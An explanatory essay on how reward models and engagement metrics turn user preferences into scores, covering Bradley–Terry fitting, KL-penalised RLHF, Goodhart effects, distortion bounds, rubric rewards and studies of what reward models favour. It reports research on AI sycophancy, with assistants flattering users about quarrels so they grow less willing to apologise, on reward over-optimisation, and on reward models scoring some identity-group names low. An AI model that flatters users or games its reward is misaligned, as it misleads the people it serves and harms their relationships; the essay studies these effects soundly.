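# How reward models and engagement metrics turn users' values into scores, and what that does to the values

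## Values, proxies and the three ways a score can go wrong

Developers train AI assistants partly on a score that predicts which answers people will prefer, and operators of social feeds order posts by a score that predicts which ones people will click, watch or reply to. Each score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case what users want. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have studied how much of a person's values such a score leaves out, and whether people who use these systems come to care about different things.

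### Behaviour, preference and value

Suppose a user has quarrelled with a close friend. She describes the quarrel to an AI assistant and asks what to do. Later, still upset, she searches a social feed for posts by people who have been through something similar. She wants to be comforted, to know the truth about her own part in the quarrel, and to keep the friend. These wants can conflict. The most comforting answer may be that the friend behaved badly, but that may be false, and acting on it may end the friendship.

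Requests like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of sampled conversations with Claude, and that 12% of these guidance conversations were about relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

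A user's behaviour is anything she does that a system can record, such as typing a message, giving a thumbs-up or spending ten seconds on a post. A preference is a choice or ranking between particular options, as when she picks the gentler of two answers. A value is something she takes to matter across many situations, such as honesty or friendship, and uses to judge particular choices. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction and illustrates it with an assistant that answers a professor's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant refuses because it has an accurate record of the professor refusing such requests before, but the professor would have granted this one out of care for the student.

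Inferring preferences from behaviour is unreliable for a different reason. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many users disapprove of the outrage in their feeds but engage with it anyway. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the related case of a guilty pleasure, where a person enjoys a film but wishes she did not, and a record of what she watched reflects only the enjoyment.

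We can learn little about people's reasons from their choices, even sincere ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited its objective advice. If a developer keeps only the choices, preferences for comfort and for candour count towards the same score, and the flattering assistant scores highest.

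*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the habit of inferring values from choices to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that what people do reveals their values or goals. The paper argues that AI researchers have largely adopted this assumption without considering alternatives. A review that Hegemann and colleagues cite supports this claim. Of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. Choices are still evidence about values, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that they are reliable only for the options people actually encounter. For example, a user's choice between a flattering answer and a blunt one reveals little about how she would have judged a kind and candid answer she never saw.

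### What the systems do

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. That writing contains cruel and foolish replies to people in distress as well as wise ones, so this training alone does not make the model a good adviser. Developers therefore train it further to make some kinds of answer more likely than others.

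A reward model supplies one of the signals for this further training. It takes a request and a possible answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from comparisons in which people or other AI systems pick the better of two answers to the same request. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links those picks to scores. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. When the comparisons come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After the quarrel, the user receives an answer that earlier training has shaped towards what other people preferred in other conversations.

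A recommender system selects and orders items that already exist, such as posts or videos. For each item, it predicts what the user will do, such as click, reply, or watch to the end, and a ranking formula combines these predictions into a single score. The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed. The system uses what she does next as data for later predictions, so a night spent reading about broken friendships affects what she sees in the morning.

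### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. Later writers generalised this into Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation itself breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this happens.

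The simplest way a score can go wrong is selection for error. Any inexact score is part signal and part noise, so the highest-scoring answer tends to be one whose score the noise has raised. Selection can also reach extreme cases that are unlike any in which someone checked the score against the goal. The system may also raise a sign of quality without raising the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as a hypothetical example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no better. Finally, other people may exploit the score for their own ends, for example by writing posts to suit a feed's ranking.

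How much harm follows depends on the errors in the score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the intended goal and ξ is the discrepancy between goal and score. They represent harder optimisation by raising a threshold m, keeping only the cases where M exceeds it, and tracking the average of G. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the average of G keeps rising in proportion to m. If the two are also independent, the proportion is the variance of G divided by the variance of M, so when the goal has twice as much variance as the error, about two thirds of every extra point of score is real benefit. The correlation between score and goal among the remaining cases still falls towards zero, so the score stops being informative there. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because pursuing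 a higher score still increases G on average.

Other assumptions give worse results. In the weak form of the law, the average of G stalls below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. In the paper's example of the strong form, very large errors are far more common than very large benefits, and large errors tend to occur where the benefit is small, so a high threshold selects almost entirely for error. In practice a developer sees only M, not G or ξ, and so cannot tell from the score alone which of these situations applies.

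### Three failures and the evidence for each

A score can go wrong in three ways. It may miss something the user values, a system may optimize it past the point where it tracks what the user values, or the user's values may change. Goodhart's law describes only part of this. Complaints that "the algorithm" distorts what people care about often combine all three problems, but each can occur alone, and a study designed to detect one may miss the others.

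Much of the evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people to different versions of a system by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them points to the version as its cause. It also guards against mistaking a correlation for a cause. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of people with more bookshelves having healthier gums, but only because wealthier people tend to have both. An effect size, written d, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, so that readers can compare studies that use different scales. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of height in a sample of young men and women, where d was 0.86 and a randomly chosen man had a 72% chance of being taller than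 a randomly chosen woman. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these are rough guides. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter even at a d of 0.1.

A score can miss a value even when nobody is optimising anything. If a user asks about a quarrel with a friend and gives the answer a thumbs-up as soon as she reads it, the rating cannot reflect whether the two were still speaking a month later. That gap exists even if the developer never trains on the rating and her values stay the same. To detect it, researchers need a second measurement that does not derive from the score. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing one for quarrels. In the study, 800 people discussed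 a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering assistant. Those who talked to the flattering one rated its answers as better. They also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

For someone who wants to keep her friend, the rating here conflicts with that value. The experiment is weaker evidence for participants in general, because it did not establish that each of them wanted to save the relationship or owed an apology. Two companion experiments partly address whether an apology was owed. They used written dilemmas in which an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong, and flattery again made participants less willing to make amends.

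If a score misses a value, collecting more of the same data does not fix it. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that a feed could do its assigned task of predicting engagement perfectly and still serve its users badly, because fast and emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements and dominate the recorded data. The argument is theoretical, and testing it would require asking people directly what they want on reflection and comparing their answers with their clicks.

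Over-pursuit can begin with a score that works. Suppose people comparing answers about quarrels prefer those that first acknowledge the user's hurt, and that they are right to do so among ordinary answers, because an upset person listens better after feeling heard. As the developer trains the model towards higher scores, acknowledgement grows until it crowds out any mention of the user's own part in the quarrel. Nobody's values have changed, and the score was accurate wherever anyone had checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the physical parallel of an instrument that measures wind speed well up to its design limit but reads too low beyond it. Conversely, a score with errors can remain worth pursuing however hard the system pushes, as in the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe.

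Researchers cannot detect over-pursuit from a single comparison between two assistants. Cheng and colleagues show that flattery raises ratings and lowers the willingness to repair, but they do not track how either changes as training against a score continues. To see where the score and the value diverge, researchers need to measure each independently in the same system at successive levels of optimisation.

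Users' reported values can also shift during a conversation in which the AI is not trying to raise a score such as approval or attention. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 US adults either to talk through someone else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. The assistants were told not to recommend a course of action, and their instructions named no values. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked with an assistant gave more weight to personal concerns such as achievement, relative to social ones, than those who had only read (d between 0.37 and 0.51). By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Companies had already trained these assistants on human preferences, so the experiment does not rule out an influence from that training.

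To show that values have changed, researchers need to measure the values themselves before and after, with a comparison group and a later follow-up. A changed choice is not enough, since the participants who became less willing to apologise may have valued their friendships as much as ever and concluded that the other person was at fault. Ashton and Franklin point out that a person may welcome a shift that a recommender caused, and that nobody can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without learning what she wants her preferences to be. Values can also change through the numbers that users see, such as counts of likes, which may come to dominate a person's own reasoning. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture.

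The timing of measurement also matters, because a change in a user's values can hide an earlier error in the score. Suppose the feed keeps showing the user stories of people who cut off their friends and felt better for it, and after some months she cares less about keeping friends. Her clicks now match her values more closely than on the night of the quarrel. A researcher who compared the two only then would conclude that the score had reflected her values all along.

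## How a reward model turns comparisons into one number

Something a person cares about can be lost at every step between a rater's choice and the trained assistant, even before anyone optimizes the score too hard and even if users' values stay the same.

### What a pick records

Suppose a company shows a rater the message about the quarrel along with two replies. One is flattering and puts all the blame on the friend. The other is kind about the user's hurt but frank about her own part in the quarrel. The rater clicks on one, and the company stores the message, both replies and the rater's choice.

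Some projects have asked people to compare more than two texts at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, people chose the best of four texts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine replies at a time. Developers often split such rankings into pairs before training, so a ranking of nine replies becomes 36 pairs, each recording which reply ranked higher.

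The rater may know nothing about either friend and clicks before anyone has acted on the advice, so the record leaves out any later regret. It also leaves out the rater's reasons. Two people may both pick the frank reply, one because it is true and the other because the flattering one was badly written, and they would disagree about a frank reply full of spelling mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it orders two options but leaves out the honesty, kindness or humour that made one of them better. Without those reasons, a developer can hardly predict how the person would judge something new.

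A rater's choice also doesn't show how strong their preference was. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues compare a population in which everyone is indifferent between two replies with one that splits evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Each reply wins half its comparisons in both populations, so one comparison per person isn't enough to tell the populations apart. Two comparisons per person would be enough if preferences vary across people in a sufficiently regular way.

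Asking labelers how strongly they prefer a reply seems to add fairly little time. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labelers compared more than 25,000 pairs of replies and stated how much they would pay for their preferred reply. They reported that this made each item take roughly 6–10% longer. Training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on the choices alone. Five labelers are too few to settle whether a dollar means the same to different people.

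### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links picks to scores. If r(A) is the score of reply A, the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

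The program then searches for the scores that would have made the recorded picks most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice it minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

This penalty is 0.13 when the winner leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. With only two replies, A and B, and many comparisons between them, the average penalty is lowest when A's lead is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons A wins. A reply that wins 75% of the time therefore ends up about 1.1 points ahead.

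This lead measures how reliably a crowd picks A, not how much better A is. A lead of 1.1 points could mean that every rater leaned mildly towards A, or that three quarters of them preferred A and the rest strongly disliked it.

The ambiguity arises because the reward model receives the request and the reply but not who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Its hypothetical example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who needed the information.

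Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in real data. In a widely used dataset, raters judged half the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless, and the combined data do not record which instruction applied. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, requests written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer in about 4% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness judgements did so in 52%, and one trained on both in 25%. The harmlessness model did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests, so dropping the helpfulness data would not have solved the problem.

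A further loss occurs because the reward model must score replies that nobody has compared. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, so the scores of all replies depend on the same internal quantities. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can score B higher than A even if every rater prefers A, because those weights fit most of the other comparisons. The proof does not show how often this happens.

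### Raising the score while staying close to the start

The developer now trains the assistant to earn a high score, with a penalty for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. Let π be the assistant in training, π_ref its starting version, and y a reply. Training maximises

(average of r(y) over the replies π gives) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average, over the replies that the new version gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the assistant concentrates on replies it used to give rarely. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

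*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* introduced the penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. The InstructGPT developers applied it at every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. If training fully succeeds, the result has an exact form:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

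Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. The penalty can therefore limit the damage from a faulty score, but it also preserves the starting model's habits, both good and bad. If the starting model gives a kind and candid reply a thousand times less often than a flattering one, the candid reply must score about 6.9 × λ higher to become equally likely.

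### A worked example

A numerical example shows the effect of losing strength of preference. Suppose a reply's benefit to a person ranges from 0 to 1. For 60% of raters, the flattering reply is worth 0.6 and the frank one 0.5. For the other 40%, the flattering reply is worth 0.1 and the frank one 0.9. The frank reply has the higher average benefit, at 0.66 against 0.40.

Raters are not perfectly consistent, so we can model each one with their own Bradley–Terry model, in which they pick A over B with probability σ(β × (benefit of A − benefit of B)). As β increases, raters' choices become less noisy, until they nearly always choose what is better for them.

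| Raters | Majority picks flattering | Minority picks flattering | Flattering wins overall | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (β = 5) | 62% | 2% | 38% | frank ahead by 0.49 |
| Near-consistent (β = 20) | 88% | almost never | 53% | flattering ahead by 0.11 |
| Fully consistent | 100% | never | 60% | flattering ahead by 0.41 |

More consistent raters produce the worse result. The two replies differ by only 0.1 for the majority, so noisy raters in that group often pick the one they value less, and at β = 5 their picks partly cancel out. The difference is 0.8 for the minority, who rarely make that mistake. Noise therefore makes the data reflect how strongly people prefer a reply, because people choose less consistently when they care less. As β rises, the majority's share of flattering picks climbs from 62% to 88%, while the minority's picks barely change because they already almost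 always chose the reply they prefer. In the limit, each person counts as one vote, regardless of how strong their preference is.

The score switches from favouring the frank reply to favouring the other one at a β of about 16, where a rater notices a difference of a tenth of the scale five times out of six. That requires a high level of consistency, so with these benefits an ordinary group of raters would probably still favour the frank reply. A larger majority, or a minority with less at stake, would lower this threshold.

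Training can then magnify a narrow lead. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and λ is 1, the lead of 0.11 raises the flattering reply's share to only 53%. With λ at 0.1 the share rises to 76%, and with λ at 0.02 it exceeds 99%, so an almost evenly divided population gets an assistant that nearly always flatters. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace divided judgements with the majority's choice even before fitting the reward model, on the assumption that disagreement is noise.

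### The voting rule inside the fit

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average probability of beating the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

At the best fit, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its average win rate in the data, because otherwise adjusting its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank replies in the same order as their average win rates in the data. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual average win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

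As a result, a reply's rank depends on which other replies it is compared with. In the example with near-consistent raters, we can add a vague reply worth 0.2 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority. Nearly everyone prefers the frank reply to the vague one, while the minority prefers the vague reply to the flattering one. The frank reply now wins 73% of its comparisons on average and the flattering reply 56%, so the frank reply gets the higher score even though no rater has changed their mind about either.

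Here the extra reply helps, but the same sensitivity makes scores depend on which replies happen to be sampled. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies to the comparisons can change the scores of unrelated replies. They also note that Borda counts favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. That may be reasonable for a question about the weather, but for advice about a friendship it can favour a bland, inoffensive reply.

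Borda counting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants the frank reply to win can mark it above every other reply and mark its strongest competitor below worse replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit does rank replies by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent from one reply to the next and follow the same distribution for every reply. Neither condition holds in the worked example, because the people who gain most from frankness gain least from flattery. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that counting strong preferences in full, which would have helped the low-income students in their example, would give more power to whoever holds the most extreme views.

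### How much benefit the comparisons can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit users could lose when a developer trains an assistant on comparisons. They take the highest average benefit that an assistant could give its users if the developer knew everyone's benefits exactly, and divide it by the average benefit from the assistant trained on comparisons. The distortion ratio is the largest value of this quotient across all possible populations. A ratio of 1 would mean that using comparisons loses no benefit, and a ratio of 2 that users might receive half of what was possible. In the worked example, always giving the flattering reply produces a quotient of 0.66 / 0.40, or 1.65.

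Their central result is a floor. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a ratio below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many users there are. For large β this is close to β/2. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value by assuming that a person picks the worst possible reply over the best possible one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the floor is about 2.34.

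The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal its best reply. In one such population, at β = 5, about 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special reply gives an average benefit of 0.20 and the others 0.08. But the minority's strong support and the majority's mild dislike balance, so every reply wins half its comparisons against every other. Each comparison is then as random as a coin flip, and with many replies on offer, no method can find the special one except by luck. As in the worked example, the loss arises because the curve σ is steep for small differences in benefit and flat for large ones. The floor is the ratio of the curve's slope at zero to its average slope over the whole range.

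Collecting more comparisons per person might in principle avoid this floor, since a method could then look for patterns within each person's answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the floor still holds for any method that gives little weight to a reply that loses to every other reply by majority vote, including the methods in common use. Those methods differ in how close they come to the floor.

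| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | exactly the floor | exactly the floor |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β when β is large; at most the square of the floor | can grow exponentially with β; no limit at all for some ways of choosing pairs |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. In this analysis it is equivalent to RLHF and has the same ratio. Nash learning from human feedback does not use a single score. It looks for an assistant whose replies no permitted rival would beat more than half the time, mixing several replies if necessary. This also handles cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A single score cannot represent all three preferences.

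The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the assistant can give. Suppose there are three replies, A, B and C. Most people find A slightly useful and B useless, but a tiny minority loves B. C is very popular and appears in almost every comparison, so the scores of A and B reflect how often each beats C, and the few people who love B can be enough to put it ahead of A. This would not matter if the assistant could learn to give C. But if the starting model almost never gives C, the KL limit keeps it rare, and training favors A or B based on scores that are a poor measure of which is better. The assistant therefore learns to give B, which most people find useless.

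These worst-case results assume that every user's benefit lies between 0 and 1 on a common scale and that everyone is equally noisy. The analysis also takes one request at a time, which sets aside the problem of scoring unfamiliar replies. The exponential result also requires the compared replies to differ greatly from what the starting model would say. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the compared replies come from the starting model. Nash learning doesn't solve the problem in every case either. In the worked example with near-consistent raters, it would also choose the flattering reply every time, because that reply wins 53% of comparisons and has only one rival.

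Actual losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and checked the outcome against ratings they had held back. They made the simulated choices fully consistent, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. Nash learning still came within a factor of 1.28, on average, of the best achievable benefit for the worst-served of six overlapping groups. A method that tailored its choices to each person's group membership reduced this factor to 1.08. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the study did not test ordinary RLHF and a disappointing coffee does less harm than bad advice about a friend.

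Giving different groups different replies can even beat giving everyone the best single reply. In the worked example, an assistant that knew each user's group could give everyone their preferred reply, for an average benefit of 0.72. It would then flatter 60% of its users, which is an improvement only if the flattering reply is really worth 0.6 to them and the other reply 0.5.

### Values without a common scale

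Some philosophers doubt that such numbers exist. The user with the quarrel wants both comfort and the truth, and the distortion ratio depends on each reply having a total benefit for her that adds the two together. Tan and colleagues argue that people's values are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that the options are good in such different ways that neither is better, nor are they equally good. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one would risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom.

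*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) sets out the standard test for telling such cases from ties. Suppose the user prefers neither the comforting reply nor the frank one, and someone then improves the comforting reply slightly, say by removing a clumsy sentence. If the two replies had been equally good, the improved one would have to be better than the frank one. If she still has no preference, they were never equally good. Scores cannot reproduce this pattern, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and any increase in one of two equal numbers puts it ahead.

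Comparison data don't show when a rater found two options hard to compare, because she has to choose one either way. Wang points out that such a choice has at least three possible explanations. The rater may have preferred the option she chose, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking the matter over. A reward model receives the same record in each case.

A long-standing argument for the single scale is that gaps in a person's preferences leave her open to exploitation. Someone who has no preference between the frank reply and either version of the comforting one might swap the improved comforting reply for the frank one, then the frank one for the original comforting reply, and end up with something worse than she started with. Tan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Wang also mentions a minority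 view among philosophers that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If that view is right, a single scale exists and the difficulty is measuring it.

The more practical reply is that any system must choose somehow, since an assistant has to send one message or another. Wang accepts this point for many automated systems. A self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Tan and colleagues likewise accept a single score for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. But needing some way to select an answer does not make the selected answer better, and this matters when the same system answers millions of people. Friends facing a hard choice between comfort and candour will settle it in different ways. A reward model applies whichever weights fit the data, and training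 then pushes every conversation in that direction. An assistant could also set out both considerations and leave the decision to the user, although under RLHF that reply must still score higher than the alternatives.

Tan and colleagues would replace the aim of satisfying preferences with norms that suit a system's role, such as what a good assistant ought to do. Wang doubts that this avoids the difficulty, because a good assistant should be both kind and honest, and these norms can conflict just as the user's values do.

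### Written principles, rubrics and AI judges

Since 2022, developers have moved some of the judging from people to written standards. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced that year, an AI system compares replies using a list of principles in ordinary language. This brings reasons back into the process, since the principles describe what makes a reply better. But Wang observes that the trade-offs between principles still happen during training, inside reward models that produce one number. Halpern and colleagues add that somebody has to choose the principles and decide what to do when they conflict, so different people's judgements still have to be combined, now about principles instead of replies.

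Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have gone further with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one kind of request or even a single request. An AI judge marks each reply against each criterion. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a typical formula. The judge awards up to a set number of points for each criterion, and the program adds up the points and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. The criteria for the quarrel might be that the reply recognises the user's hurt, is accurate about her own part, and suggests a way to make up.

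*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, argues that rubrics are a better training signal than a single overall score because they keep feedback on each dimension separate. Rubrics do make the trade-offs visible. A developer can read and dispute a weight of two points for accuracy, which nobody can do with the inside of a reward model. The survey also cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria will miss some possible goal completely. This applies to rubrics as much as to single scores, though the survey presents it as a weakness of single scores. The rubric in the example has no criterion for whether the friends were still speaking a month later, and a judge that reads only the reply could not score one.

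Most of these systems still combine the separate marks into one number. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note that adding up the marks can give different patterns of marks the same reward. A reply that comforts the user and suggests a way to make up, but misstates her part in the quarrel, gets two points out of three, and so does one that is accurate and constructive but cold. Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a statistical model used in educational testing, which gives more weight to criteria that separate good replies from bad ones, but the output is still a single number. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with criteria that depend on one another. For example, advice on how to apologise is of little use unless the reply has correctly identified what to apologise for. This method also converts the result into one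 number.

Training may not apply the weights written in a rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that when judges give graded marks, the difference in marks between meeting a criterion and failing it varies by criterion. If a judge's mark rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a reply is comforting but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it is accurate, comfort counts four times as much as accuracy, even if the developer weighted them equally.

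In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model on medical and scientific questions with each of five AI judges in turn, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the results. Averaging the judges' marks did no better than using the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and discarding replies on which they strongly disagreed did better than any judge used alone. When the raters are human, the hidden context includes who made each judgement. Developers can easily record which AI system judged each reply, but if they use only one, they build its leanings into every score.

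*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) partly replaces the single number with separate scores for each step of the model's reasoning. Its judge matches each criterion to the step it concerns, and training rewards or penalises that step instead of the whole answer, so a bad step in a sound argument can be penalised without penalising the rest. The program still adds together the marks within each step.

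## What trained reward models turn out to favour

Comparisons record so little that a reward model must get the rest of its standards from accidental patterns in the data or from the language model it started as. Researchers can look for those standards directly by having the reward model score texts they choose. Most use open models, which anyone can download and run.

### Intended and unintended features

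One early method tries to explain the score by features of the text. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used 160,800 public comparisons that Anthropic had collected on helpfulness and harmlessness. They examined two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, only one of which had trained on these comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each reply for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two that training was meant to reward, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were ones a model might reward by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted a linear regression:

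score = baseline for the pair + sum of β × (1 if the reply has the feature, 0 if not) + error

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. In the model without the Anthropic data, β was −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. In the model with it, the values were 2.09 and 0.81. The training therefore did much of what its designers wanted, but eloquence still added almost 40% as many points as harmlessness.

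In 26% of pairs, the trained model nevertheless gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the human labels rather than in the model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs where both reward models contradicted it, compared with 86% where both agreed with it. This doesn't prove the people wrong, because language models can share a mistake. Rewriting a sample of replies in a different tone while keeping their meaning gave clearer evidence of an unintended influence. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and of the features tested, only a change in how positive a reply sounded had a statistically significant effect.

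### Scoring every one-word answer

A regression can only find features that somebody thought to label. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing features in advance by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000. Nearly all ten models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking.

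The models' scores differed a good deal, even between two from the same developer. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and the Llama-based one to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. It averaged 0.55 between models and 0.29 between models and visitors, meaning they agreed on roughly 78% and 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The site's visitors are not a representative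 sample and they saw pictures, so some of the gap between models and people is expected. The differences between models are harder to justify, because developers often treat highly ranked reward models as interchangeable.

Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Many words scored badly on both the original question and one asking for the "worst" thing, while a few evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. If the scores reflected a single scale from bad to good, asking for the worst would have roughly reversed the ranking. The scores also separated positive words more finely when the question was positive, and negative words more finely when it was negative, although only five of the ten models showed the second pattern. Raters normally say which reply is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suspect this may make reward models least discriminating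 among harmful replies, where distinctions matter most for safety training. They did not test this by training a model on judgments of which reply is worse.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect remained in eight models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best" after an adjustment for how positive each word was, which could have explained the effect because positive words are more common in English. A likely source is the underlying language model, which learned to predict common words before it was trained to score answers.

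The most troubling result is that the models gave low scores to the names of some identity groups. EloEverything's visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the table of extremes, below almost all the stray code. A search over slightly longer answers found "Jews" in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, so the low score can't simply mean that the model rates the group as bad. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names lose points because they appear so often in hateful examples, which raters reject. They couldn't check this because the training data was poorly documented.

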